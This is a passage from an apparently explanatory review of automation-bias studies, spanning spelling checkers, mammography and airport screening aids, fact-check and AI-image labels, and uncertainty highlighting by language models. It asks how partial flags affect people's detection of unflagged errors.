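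With the checker on, the weaker readers corrected the underlined errors about as well as the stronger ones. The two groups also became equal on the unflagged errors, but only because the stronger readers got worse. They had found the most unflagged errors with the checker off, but left nearly twice as many uncorrected with it on. Both groups also introduced errors into correct text by following the false flags.

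The checker probably did the stronger readers more harm than good. They could already find most of the errors it underlined, so they gained little from the correct flags, and they did worse on the unflagged errors and the false flags. This is the unfavorable case in the break-even condition, where the gain on flagged errors is too small to offset the other losses.

Only half of the flags in this letter were correct. In the digit experiment, people showed no reliance on green cues when 75% of the red cues were correct, so one might expect the students to have distrusted unflagged text too, but they may not have noticed how many of the flags were wrong. Someone who accepts a false flag as a helpful correction has no reason to trust the checker less, so false flags can make a reviewer wary of unflagged text only if she recognises them as false.

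The students had presumably used such checkers before, and one letter may not have changed their opinion of them. If they thought the checker caught most errors, that opinion was too favorable. In a test by Kies, Word 2003 detected only six of the 20 most common grammatical errors. But writers rarely hear about errors that both they and the checker missed.

### Choosing between missed errors and false flags

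In *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) built on this work by varying the checker's threshold. Their 47 participants each edited four passages of about 650 words with a simulated spelling checker that highlighted words but suggested no corrections. The checker used a sensitive setting for one easy and one difficult passage, and a strict setting for the other two. The table, calculated from the experiment's design, shows what the checker did in each passage.

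| Passage and setting | Misspellings flagged | Misspellings missed | False flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, sensitive | 13 | 0 | 9 | 59% | 100% |
| Easy, strict | 7 | 6 | 3 | 70% | 54% |
| Difficult, sensitive | 17 | 0 | 12 | 59% | 100% |
| Difficult, strict | 10 | 7 | 5 | 67% | 59% |

The checker made the same total number of mistakes in both settings, so the experiment compared missed errors with false flags one for one. Gadala and colleagues counted the misspellings participants left in the text and the correct words they changed to incorrect ones.

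On the easy passages, the better editors made 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting. That setting missed nothing, so they only had to judge the highlighted words. With the strict setting, they had fewer false flags to dismiss but had to find six misspellings themselves. The weaker editors did better with the strict setting on the easy passages and with the sensitive setting on the difficult ones.

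This result is less certain than it may seem from the 30% figure. When Gadala and colleagues measured ability with a separate dictation test, which setting worked better on the easy passages no longer depended reliably on ability. They also had no condition without a checker, so the experiment can't show whether either setting made people less vigilant.

The 35 participants who preferred one of the two settings were not significantly more likely to choose the one with which they made fewer errors. Adjusting an AI system's flags until users are satisfied may therefore not improve the documents they produce.

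### Mammograms with missing prompts

In breast screening, computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays). Radiologists look at the image and these marks, which they call prompts, then decide whether to call the woman back for further tests.

Zheng and colleagues (2001) varied the precision and recall of the prompts. Lowering either one made radiologists miss more abnormalities in areas without a prompt. Gadala and colleagues add that these radiologists sometimes did better without the software than with an unreliable version of it.

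Radiologists who saw many false prompts found less in the unprompted areas, which contradicts the hope that poor flags will at least keep people alert. False alarms seemed to make the student pilots and the participants in the digit experiment less trusting of the aid's silence. If the radiologists had reacted the same way, they should have searched the unprompted areas more thoroughly and found more there.

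One possible reason is that a false prompt can take attention away from an unprompted cancer in the same image. In the digit experiment, each image had only one cue, so a false red cue on one image could not distract anyone from a 3 on another. A long AI-written document is more like a mammogram, because a reviewer has to deal with false flags and look for unflagged errors in the same text.

The result for recall is harder to interpret than the result for false prompts. Adding false prompts leaves the same abnormalities unprompted, but lowering recall changes which ones lack a prompt, so the unprompted abnormalities may have been harder or easier to see than before.

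Radiologists may still draw sensible conclusions from the absence of a flag when they are told the software's error rates. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022), radiologists estimated how likely cancer was, given the software's result and its error rates. They took the false-alarm rate into account when the software reported cancer, but not when it reported no cancer.

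Ignoring the false-alarm rate when a mammogram is unmarked is nearly correct, because that rate barely changes the chance that the mammogram shows cancer. But the radiologists were estimating a probability, so their estimates do not show how carefully they would search an image full of false prompts.

### Cancers that the software missed

AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, reported in 2008 on a study in which 50 readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, with and without CAD. On average the software made no difference to how many cancers they detected. But when Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues analysed the data further, they found that readers were less likely to call a woman back when the software placed no prompts, whether or not she had cancer. (For individual areas of the image, the article reports the opposite, that readers were more likely to mark an area without a prompt.)

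An average effect of zero can therefore result from a gain on prompted cancers and a loss on unprompted ones. Alberdi's later analysis also found that 13.5% of the decisions to call back a woman with cancer were due to a feature of the image other than the cancer. A study that counts only correct decisions about patients would treat these as detected cancers, although the reader had not marked the tumour.

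Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) separated readers by ability and cancers by difficulty. According to Gadala and colleagues, the software helped the less able readers more, mostly with the easier cancers. With difficult cancers, it reduced detection only among the more able readers. This matches the pattern in Galletta's letter, where the people who could find the unflagged errors unaided had the most to lose.

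Gilbert, Astley and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (2008), which used mammograms from routine British screening. Eight readers called back 82% of the women whose cancer had a prompt on it, but only 15% of those whose cancer had none. The researchers cite the 29 women in the second group as evidence that readers "were not misled by the absence of a correctly placed prompt".

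The 29 cases show that readers sometimes disagreed with the software when it gave no prompt. But these readers did not judge the same mammograms without CAD, so the cases can't rule out that missing prompts affected their decisions. The gap between 82% and 15% doesn't show that missing prompts misled readers, because the unprompted cancers may have been harder to see. Many were diagnosed only years later, and some may have been almost invisible when the mammogram was taken. Of the cancers found at the original screening, 94% had a prompt.

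The reading procedure may also have protected the readers, because they had to examine each mammogram and write down any abnormality before they saw the prompts. A radiologist who sees the prompts from the start has no such record of her own opinion.

### Radiologists with newer AI systems

The software in these studies is old, and it produced many false prompts. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested a current commercial AI system on ten readers from the British screening service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with it. The researchers chose a set with far more AI mistakes than usual. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and placed false prompts on 14 of the 20 normal mammograms.

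| Median result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of the cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Correct clearance of normal mammograms with false prompts | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second on the cancers the AI missed | 0.47 | 0.44 |

The drop in detection is large, and it occurred among experienced professionals looking at the same cancers, but it doesn't by itself prove that they trusted the AI too much. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, a person who used an aid perfectly had about as large a drop in detection on the problems the aid missed, in exchange for fewer false reports.

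Whether such a loss matters overall depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. In this test set, readers' detection rate for the 26 prompted cancers would have had to rise by about 17 percentage points to offset the loss on the 14 unprompted ones. If the AI had prompted 90% of the cancers, a rise of less than four points would have been enough.

The order of the two rounds allows another possible explanation. Every reader worked without AI first, so anything that made them less willing to call women back in the second round would have lowered detection and raised correct clearance, which is the pattern in the table. Comparing the rounds on normal mammograms without prompts could have helped to test this, but there were only six. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) lists this small number and the readers' limited experience of working with AI among the study's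 limitations.

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) found that the same aid can affect individual radiologists very differently. Three radiologists looked for lung nodules, which are small lumps, in 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspicious areas. The researchers told them that the boxes had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. Twelve of the images contained a nodule but no box. One radiologist found eight of these nodules without the aid and only two with it. The other two found slightly more with the aid, going from seven to eight and from five to seven.

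Together, the three found 20 of a possible 36 without the boxes and 17 with them, so the loss of vigilance looks slight on average. The radiologist with the large drop agreed with the aid on 95% of images and spent about five seconds on each, compared with 13 to 15 seconds for the others. With three people and 12 nodules, this is little more than an anecdote, but it suggests that an organisation should check how each reviewer handles unflagged errors.

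When an aid's recall is very high, readers can depend on it completely and still do better than without it. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (2026), readers examined images from a camera that patients swallow. They recorded 1,532 of 1,550 lesions with AI and 1,339 without it. The AI had flagged every lesion they recorded with its help, so they found none by themselves. This did little harm because the AI had flagged at least 98.8% of the lesions. If it had flagged only 60%, readers who found nothing else would have done much worse than with no aid.

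Some other evidence suggests that professionals stay critical of AI. British and many other European screening programs use two readers for each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared second readers who followed an AI with second readers who followed a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI rather than a human. This result combines missed cancers with false suspicions, so it can't show how critically readers treated mammograms the AI hadn't flagged. Final accuracy was also lower with the AI (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised too many false suspicions at the chosen threshold.

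AI can also look much better in studies of overall performance than in studies of the cancers it misses. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026) points out that a week after Taib's paper appeared in *Radiology*, the same journal published a study in which AI brought the cancer detection rate of general radiologists closer to that of breast specialists. Both results can be true, because AI can help readers find more cancers in total while they find fewer of the ones the AI misses.

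### Rare cancers and warnings that the aid is fallible

Cancers appear in fewer than 1% of screening mammograms, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Most experiments, including Taib's, use a much higher proportion of images with cancer. The psychologist Melina Kunar has studied the combined effect of rare targets and imperfect marks on people without medical training. The researchers paste a tumour into some of the real mammograms that participants search, and a red box sometimes marks a suspicious area.

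*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) tested whether a warning would help. In each of three experiments, half of the 40 participants read that the boxes were helpful, and the other half read that they could be harmful. The table shows the boxes in the second and third experiments, which differed mainly in how common cancer was.

| | Cancer in half the images | Cancer in a tenth of the images |
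|---|---|---|
| Images | 200 | 1,000 |
| Cancers with a correct box | 60 | 60 |
| Cancers with a box in the wrong place | 20 | 20 |
| Cancers with no box in the image | 20 | 20 |
| Boxes on images without cancer | 25 | 225 |
| Precision of the boxes | 57% | 20% |
| Chance that an image without a box contains cancer | 21% | 3% |

In the first experiment, a mild warning that the boxes were likely to make people miss a cancer if used incorrectly had no effect. For the other two, Kunar and Watson warned participants much more strongly, saying that people rely on the boxes and fail to search properly, that the boxes are often wrong, and that participants should ignore the boxes.

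When half the images contained cancer, participants with the strong warning missed fewer cancers that had a box in the wrong place, although the statistical evidence was weak. When only a tenth contained cancer, the warning did not reduce these misses. In both experiments, the warning reduced false reports on images with a false box and did not make people miss more correctly marked cancers.

Warning participants that the aid was often wrong, rather than telling them it was very helpful, made no detectable difference to how many cancers they missed in images without a box. In the second experiment, the warned participants also took no longer over each image, averaging 1.6 seconds compared with 1.7 for the others. The warning seems to have made people doubt the boxes more without making them search unmarked images any harder. A notice that an AI system's flags may be wrong could fail in the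 same way, because reviewers would still have to infer that unflagged text may be wrong too.

All participants saw boxes on some images, so these experiments can't show how many cancers people would have found without an aid. Kunar and Watson cite two earlier studies, by Kunar and colleagues (2017) and by Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in which people missed more cancers when the aid was wrong than when there was no aid.

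### Knives missed beside a false explosives alarm

An aid that flags one kind of problem can make people miss another kind. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) studied this with professional screeners at an international airport in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*. Each of the 99 screeners in the final sample searched 534 X-ray images of cabin baggage for bombs, guns and knives. A simulated detector drew a red frame around possible explosives. It marked 48 of the 64 bombs and gave 32 false alarms, so its precision was 60%.

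The three groups differed only in where the false alarms fell. For one group, they all fell on harmless bags. For another, they all fell on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image. For the third, they were split evenly between the two kinds of bag.

Screeners missed more knives, by about eight percentage points, when some or all of the false alarms fell on bags with weapons. Only a quarter or half of the knives were in bags with a false alarm, so the effect on those bags was probably larger. The effect was weaker and less consistent for guns, which are easier to see. Screeners found at least 90% of the bombs in every group.

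One group of screeners saw false alarms only on bags with weapons, so a screener who recognised a false alarm could have inferred that the bag contained a gun or knife. This group dismissed misplaced alarms more often than the group whose false alarms fell on both kinds of bag, but still found fewer knives than the group whose false alarms fell on harmless bags.

AI flags can be just as specialised. A system might mark dates and figures that it can't confirm but be unable to detect a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. If reviewers behave like the screeners, a reviewer who checks a flagged date and finds it correct may then overlook a faulty inference in the same paragraph, even if she knows that the flags concern only facts.

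### Why people miss more unflagged errors

The simplest explanation is that people search less. They look at the marked spots, assume the aid has dealt with the rest, and never look where the unflagged error is. Galletta and colleagues thought the stronger readers in their study had become lazy in this way. Huegli and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) in which people mainly inspected the marked areas. Taib and colleagues also favour this explanation. In a passage that Hall quotes, they write that "reduced search effort and fewer pauses occurred" when the AI failed to mark the right area.

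Their measurements support this only weakly. Detection of cancers the AI missed fell by almost half, but the rate of fixations fell by only about 6%. Readers' fixations were 0.02 seconds shorter with AI. Taib and colleagues report this in their abstract for normal mammograms with false prompts, while AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports it for the cancers the AI missed. Neither measure shows how much of the image readers looked at.

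Three other studies did measure that, with conflicting results:

- Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms. With AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent longer looking at the cancers.
- Matsumoto's three radiologists covered more of the lungs with boxes than without, by about ten percentage points.
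- Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Suspicious minds*, found no difference among non-experts, who covered about 65% of artificial images with or without an aid.

Covering less of an image doesn't necessarily lead to more misses. The radiologists in Gommers's study became better overall at telling cancers from normal mammograms, in about the same time as before. Matsumoto's radiologists covered more of the image, yet one of them missed most of the unmarked nodules. That study measured coverage only on images where a box correctly marked the nodule, so the radiologist may have searched differently when there was no box.

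Another explanation is that people notice the unflagged error and are unsure about it, but dismiss it because the aid has not marked it. Alberdi and colleagues suggested this in 2009, and Gadala and colleagues describe how it would work. A skilled reader hesitates over a faint shadow, then decides it is harmless because the software has not marked it. A less skilled reader would have missed the shadow anyway, so the lack of a mark does not make her performance worse.

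This accounts for why the more able people lose the most, which less searching does not easily explain. It fits both Galletta's letter and Povyakalo's difficult cancers. It could also explain why Taib's readers became better at clearing normal mammograms that carried false prompts. Without AI, they may have called a woman back because of a spot that the AI later left unmarked. On one normal mammogram shown in AuntMinnie, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did with AI, even though the image then carried three false prompts. The AI had given those prompts low scores, which may also have reassured the readers.

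Du-Crow and colleagues come closest to observing this process directly. Their software showed a prompt only if a participant clicked on a suspicious spot that had one. More than 40 people took part in each of two experiments. Participants marked the spot as a target 87% of the time after a correct prompt, 68% of the time after a false prompt, and only about 3% of the time after a click that produced no prompt. A typical participant made around 100 such clicks, and Du-Crow and colleagues suggest that people took the lack of a prompt as reassurance.

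Participants left the spot unmarked after the other 97% of these clicks. Some of the clicks may have been idle curiosity, so that figure probably overstates how often the lack of a prompt changed anyone's mind. Overall, the aid had no significant effect on how many targets people found or how many false marks they placed. The software had a prompt for 90% of the targets, so the lack of a prompt could have misled people about only the few that remained.

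Kunar and Watson's first experiment offers further evidence that marks can affect judgment as well as search. Participants who found a tumour also had to say whether it was cancerous or benign. When the box was in the wrong place, those who found a cancer were more likely to call it benign. Kunar's group has found this effect in some of its experiments but not all.

False marks can also distract people from unflagged errors. This is the most natural explanation for why more false prompts led to more misses elsewhere in Zheng's study, and why airport screeners missed knives. In Kunar and Watson's first experiment, participants missed more cancers when a box marked the wrong place than in any other condition, including when the image had no box. The distraction doesn't have to slow people down. Huegli's screeners took about the same time in all three groups, which suggests that a false alarm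 changes where people look or when they feel they have finished.

Distraction can't be the only cause, because the radiologist in Matsumoto's study missed 10 of 12 nodules in images that had no box. Each explanation is probably partly right, and each suggests a different remedy. More precise flags should help people find unflagged errors if distraction is the problem, but might make matters worse if people use the absence of a flag to settle their doubts, because they would have more reason to trust it.

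Showing the marks later could help in either case. Kunar and Watson report that in Kunar's *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), people missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared after they had searched the image than when the marks were there from the start. A reviewer of AI output could likewise read the document and note her own doubts before turning on the flags. She could still drop a correct doubt after seeing that the system had not flagged the sentence, so she would need to check each doubt anyway. Reading the whole document first would also use up much of the time that the flags were supposed to save.

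## Warnings on some news headlines and belief in the others

After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began attaching the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" to news stories that fact-checkers had judged false. Inventing a story is much easier than disproving one, so many false stories never got a tag. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that people believe a false headline without a warning slightly more when other headlines carry one. They named this the implied truth effect.

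Untagged headlines resemble unflagged sentences more closely than the green-lit items in the alarm experiments do, because they carry no mark of approval.

### How much the tags changed belief

In the first study, 5,271 Americans each rated the accuracy of 24 headlines in the style of Facebook posts, half of them true and half false. One group saw no tags. The other group saw the "Disputed" tag on six of the 12 false headlines. Pennycook and colleagues varied which six, so they could compare ratings of the same false headlines when they were tagged, when only others were tagged, and when none were tagged. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate).

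| Headline | No tags in the set | Tags on half the false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a tag | – | 0.187 |
| False, without a tag | 0.220 | 0.229 |
| True, without a tag | 0.530 | 0.542 |

The tag lowered belief in the headlines that carried it by about 0.032 and raised belief in the others by about 0.011, a third as much. Both effects are small, and Pennycook and colleagues suggest that many participants overlooked the tag or did not understand it. Of the participants who had seen tags and were asked about the untagged headlines, 21.5% said that someone had checked and verified those headlines.

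The tag worked better on false headlines that suited the reader's politics, lowering their ratings from 0.253 to 0.210. Ratings of false headlines that went against the reader's politics fell less, from 0.187 to 0.164. This is evidence against the theory that people reject politically unwelcome corrections. The implied truth effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds of headline, or between supporters of Clinton and Trump. However, the Benton Institute's *Tagging fake news on Facebook doesn't work, study says* had reported, from early results, that tags could increase belief in fake news among Trump supporters and adults under 26.

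### The two meanings of a missing tag

A headline may lack a tag because fact-checkers examined it and found it true, or because they never examined it. Pennycook and colleagues built a Bayesian model of a reader who can't tell which. The reader starts with beliefs about how likely the headline is to be true, how likely fact-checkers are to have examined it, and how often they make mistakes.

Suppose she thinks that 40 of every 100 headlines are true, that fact-checkers examine half of all headlines, and that they misjudge 10% of those they examine. She can then reason as follows:

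1. The fact-checkers examine 20 true headlines and 30 false ones. They pass 18 of the true ones and, by mistake, 3 of the false ones. They tag the other 29.
2. They never examine the remaining 50 headlines, of which 20 are true.
3. That leaves 71 headlines without a tag. Of the 21 that passed a check, 86% are true. Of the 50 that nobody checked, 40% are true.
4. Her belief in an untagged headline should be the average of 86% and 40%, weighted by the size of each group: (21/71) × 86% + (50/71) × 40%, or about 54%.

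The missing tag has raised her belief from 40% to 54%. Her belief would rise more if she thought fact-checkers examined a larger share of headlines, because she would then give more weight to the possibility that this one was checked and passed.

| Share she thinks they examine | Untagged headlines | Of these, checked and passed | Belief in an untagged headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 40% |
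| 10% | 94 | 4 | 42% |
| 50% | 71 | 21 | 54% |
| 90% | 48 | 38 | 76% |
| 100% | 42 | 42 | 86% |

In general, if *p* is her initial belief, *c* the chance of a check and *e* the chance of a mistake, her new belief is

*p*(1 − *ce*) / [*p*(1 − *ce*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*(1 − *e*))]

This is higher than *p* whenever she thinks fact-checkers check some headlines and are right more often than wrong. David Rand, one of the researchers, therefore calls the implied truth effect "actually perfectly rational" in Dizikes (2020), *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*.

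The inference that untagged headlines were more likely to be true was also correct on average in the experiment. With six false headlines tagged, 12 of the 18 untagged ones were true, or 67%, compared with 50% of the full set. The accuracy scale does not measure probability directly, but a rise of 0.011 looks much smaller than this information justified. However, the untagged false headlines gained credibility along with the true ones.

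### What happened when true headlines got tags too

If the effect occurs because readers don't know whether a headline was checked, it should disappear when headlines that pass a check get their own tag. A missing tag then means only that the headline wasn't checked. In the model, belief in an untagged headline returns to exactly its level before tagging.

Pennycook and colleagues tested this in a second study with 1,568 social media users willing to share political content. Each saw 32 headlines, half of them true, and said whether they would consider sharing each one. The researchers told them that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, and explained what a missing tag meant. One group saw no tags. A second saw a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines. A third saw those stamps plus a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true headlines.

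| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When only "FALSE" stamps were used, people became more willing to share unstamped false headlines, by about six percentage points. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect. The share of people who said that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines fell from 38.3% to 16.0%. That 16% had read instructions saying that unstamped headlines were unchecked, so explaining what a missing stamp means does not correct everyone's belief.

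The model predicts no change in this last condition, so it can't explain why people were less willing to share unstamped headlines than when no headlines were stamped. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that people consider more than accuracy when deciding what to share. For example, they might worry about what friends will think of them for spreading a false story.

The alarm experiments did not show whether explicit approval reassures people more than silence does. In this study, the absence of a "FALSE" stamp in the second group raised willingness to share about as much as a "TRUE" stamp did in the third.

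An AI system could copy the third condition by marking both the statements it doubts and those it has confirmed against a source, so that reviewers know the rest are unchecked. Every stamp in the experiment was correct, but a self-flagging AI would sometimes confirm a false statement, and the mark would make that error more believable.

Every tag in both studies was correct, so the studies also can't show how often warnings must be correct before people trust headlines without them. The effects were larger in the second study, but its warnings were more conspicuous and covered more of the false headlines, its participants knew how many headlines had been checked, and they were asked about sharing instead of accuracy.

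The net effect of such tags depends on how many false headlines get one, just as the total effect of flags depends on recall. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that if fact-checkers tag fewer than a third of false headlines, the tags increase average belief in false news. The estimate assumes that the implied truth effect would be as strong as it was when half or three quarters of the false headlines had tags. They acknowledge that the effect may be weaker if people think most headlines go unchecked.

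### Later research on warning labels

One experiment found no implied truth effect. Neither a "Disputed" tag nor a blunter "Rated false" tag changed how accurate people thought the untagged headlines were. A general warning about false news, however, made people believe true untagged headlines less.

Warnings reliably affect the items that carry them. *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2023) reviewed the research and concluded that labels reduce belief in misinformation and its spread. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants and found that labels worked even on people who distrusted the fact-checkers. These experiments put warnings on a high proportion of the false posts, so they offer little guidance on a system that misses most errors.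 Quartz's *The risk of putting warning labels on election misinformation* (2020) reported that researchers disagreed about whether labels reduce the total spread of misinformation on a platform.

*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence on this question as mixed, but cites an experiment in which labels from fact-checkers discouraged sharing more than labels from an AI did. In the Bayesian model, a reader who thinks the checker makes more mistakes should be less influenced by its warnings and less reassured by their absence. People who distrust an AI's flags would then be more careful with unflagged text, though none of these headline experiments tested this.

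### Labels on AI-made images

China has required labels on AI-made content since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act includes a similar rule. Some AI-made images will still go unlabelled, and people may take them for real photographs.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with news photographs and six with images made or altered with AI. Two of the three groups saw a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading", on three of the six AI images. Participants rated whether the event in each image had really happened, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

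Both labels lowered belief in the images that carried them by about 0.09, and seeing labels raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019. The rise was clearer for real photographs, at 0.024. It was only 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which correspond to unflagged errors, and the study was too small to distinguish that from no effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 participants, also found that labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

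Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found that labelling some images had almost no overall effect on how people judged unlabelled AI images. They attribute this to opposing effects of the labels, which implied that the other images were authentic but also made people more suspicious of images in general. Participants in Mei and colleagues' study of marked AI text described both reactions. If the two usually coexist, an average effect near zero could hide the fact that some reviewers have stopped checking unflagged text while others check it more.

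In these studies the label indicated where an image came from, and people judged whether the image was authentic. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) instead examined whether people believed the claim that came with an image. The 1,354 participants from the US and the EU judged 24 posts, each pairing a true or false claim with an AI-made or human-made image.

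Labels on AI images helped people reject the accompanying false claims, raising correct judgments from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people also rejected more of the true claims shown with AI images, and believed more of the false claims shown with unlabelled, human-made images. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

The labels did not indicate whether the human-made images supported true claims, so people who took a missing label as evidence of truth had no basis for doing so. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also suggest that the labels may have distracted people from ordinary misinformation by making them watch for AI images. Airport screeners may have missed knives beside false explosives alarms for a similar reason.

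A third group saw images with labeling mistakes, including some AI images with no label. These participants believed more of the false claims with AI images than the group with complete labels did. This comparison can't show that the missing labels reassured anyone, because the unlabeled images also lacked the warning that would have made people doubt them.

### When the checker has read everything

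News readers know, or can easily be told, that fact-checkers don't examine every story. But a reviewer may reasonably assume that an AI system that flags its own doubtful sentences has assessed all the others. This assumption puts her in the last row of the table in the Bayesian example, where she gives full weight to "checked and passed" and the missing tag has its greatest effect.

A reader may be right that the system checked every sentence and still trust the unflagged ones too much. Suppose 10% of the sentences are wrong and 80% of the flags are correct. If she thinks the system catches 90% of the errors, she will expect about 1% of the unflagged sentences to be wrong. If it actually catches 60%, about 4% of them are wrong. She needs to be told what share of errors the system misses, because telling her only that it checked everything would not correct her mistake and might encourage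 it.

Every correct flag in an AI-written report is also further evidence that the AI makes mistakes, whereas readers learn little about one website's story from a "FALSE" stamp on another website's story. Suppose a reviewer expects 4% of the report's sentences to be wrong, then finds enough correct flags to realise that the true figure is 10%. If the flags catch 60% of the errors, about 4% of the unflagged sentences are wrong, so she has no reason to trust them more than she did before she saw any flags. Readers in the headline model do not learn this way, because their initial belief about a headline does not depend on the tags they see on others.

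A small change in belief does not always change whether someone checks. With the 5% threshold for checking used earlier, a reviewer whose estimate drops from 10% to 9% should keep checking, while one whose estimate drops from 5.5% to 4.5% should stop. The headline and image experiments measured what people believed or would share. To find out whether a missing warning also makes people check less, researchers would have to let participants look up the stories and record how often they did.

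## Experiments with language models that mark their own doubtful output

In several experiments with language models, people could look things up, so the results show whether marks change how much people check as well as what they believe. The marks mostly concern the model's own output, so these experiments most closely match the situation of someone reviewing an AI-written report.

### How software finds the doubtful parts

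A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each token it might write next. The way to mark doubtful output that takes the least computation is to highlight the tokens that had a low probability. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes two alternatives. Software can ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of doubt, or a prompt can ask the model to state how sure it is, as a percentage or in words.

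All three methods can miss an error that the model makes with confidence. If the model has learned a wrong year, for example, that year gets a high probability, repeated answers agree on it, and the model's estimate of its own confidence draws on the same false information. Training can make the third method less reliable. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that training on human feedback makes answers more confident, probably because the people who rate them find confident answers more helpful.

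Token probabilities also produce false flags. A model may give "dates from" a low probability only because "was built in" would have worked equally well. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 analysis that found no correlation between a model's confidence scores and errors in the code it generated.

Small design choices decide which doubts the reader sees. Villavicencio and colleagues scored each word by averaging the log probabilities of its tokens, converting the average back to a probability and subtracting it from 1. If a word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, its uncertainty is

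1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.45

A program that highlights words scoring above 0.5 would leave this word unmarked, even though the model gave the word's last token only a one-in-five chance.

Software can also compare each phrase with a trusted source. This can expose confident errors, but it requires a source that covers the statement.

### Coloured figures in a search for cars

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) first tested how well people catch a language model's unmarked mistakes. Ninety people chose between pairs of cars using either a traditional search engine or a search tool built on a language model. In the last task, where the model tended to give a wrong measurement, 93% of the people using the search engine chose the right car, compared with 47% of those using the model. Nobody who got a wrong answer from the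 model asked it again.

In the second experiment, 120 people used a language model for three tasks, each a choice between two cars based on the ratio of cargo space to length. One group saw the model's answers in plain text. Another saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. A third group saw the same red marks, with every other measurement in green. The model was mostly right and confident in the first two tasks. In the third, its first answer was often wrong, with low confidence.

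| | No colours | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per task, tasks 1 and 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Queries, task 3 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Correct choice, task 3 | 26% | 53% | 58% |

Without colours, people did worse than chance in task 3 because most followed the model and chose the wrong car. Each set of colours at least doubled the share who chose correctly, mainly by prompting people to ask again.

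The experiment can't show how people respond when a wrong figure is green, because Spatharioti and colleagues arranged for the model to have low confidence in its errors. They report no separate result for high-confidence errors.

The first two tasks hint at how people treat unflagged output, since most figures in them were green or unmarked. People who saw colours did not ask fewer questions than those who saw plain text, and those who saw green marks took slightly longer. But the people who saw colours had seen few red marks by then, so they had little reason to trust a figure because it wasn't red.

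The experiment also made checking unusually effective, because the researchers had put the true measurements into the model's hidden instructions for every query except the first one in task 3. People who asked again could therefore get the right figure. An ordinary model often repeats its mistake, as in the trivia test by Lukas Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, so a real user who responds to a red mark by asking the same model again would gain less than these participants did.

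Highlights had less effect in an experiment where people could not look up the answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two logic questions from a law school admission test and asked them to count the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from a language model and answered again. Highlighting uncertain words changed their reliance on the advice less than the other two interventions, one of which was a simple warning to verify the advice. It also worsened their opinion of the advice. A reader who sees a red word in an argument about logic has a reason to doubt it, but can't learn from the highlight which of the other four options is right.

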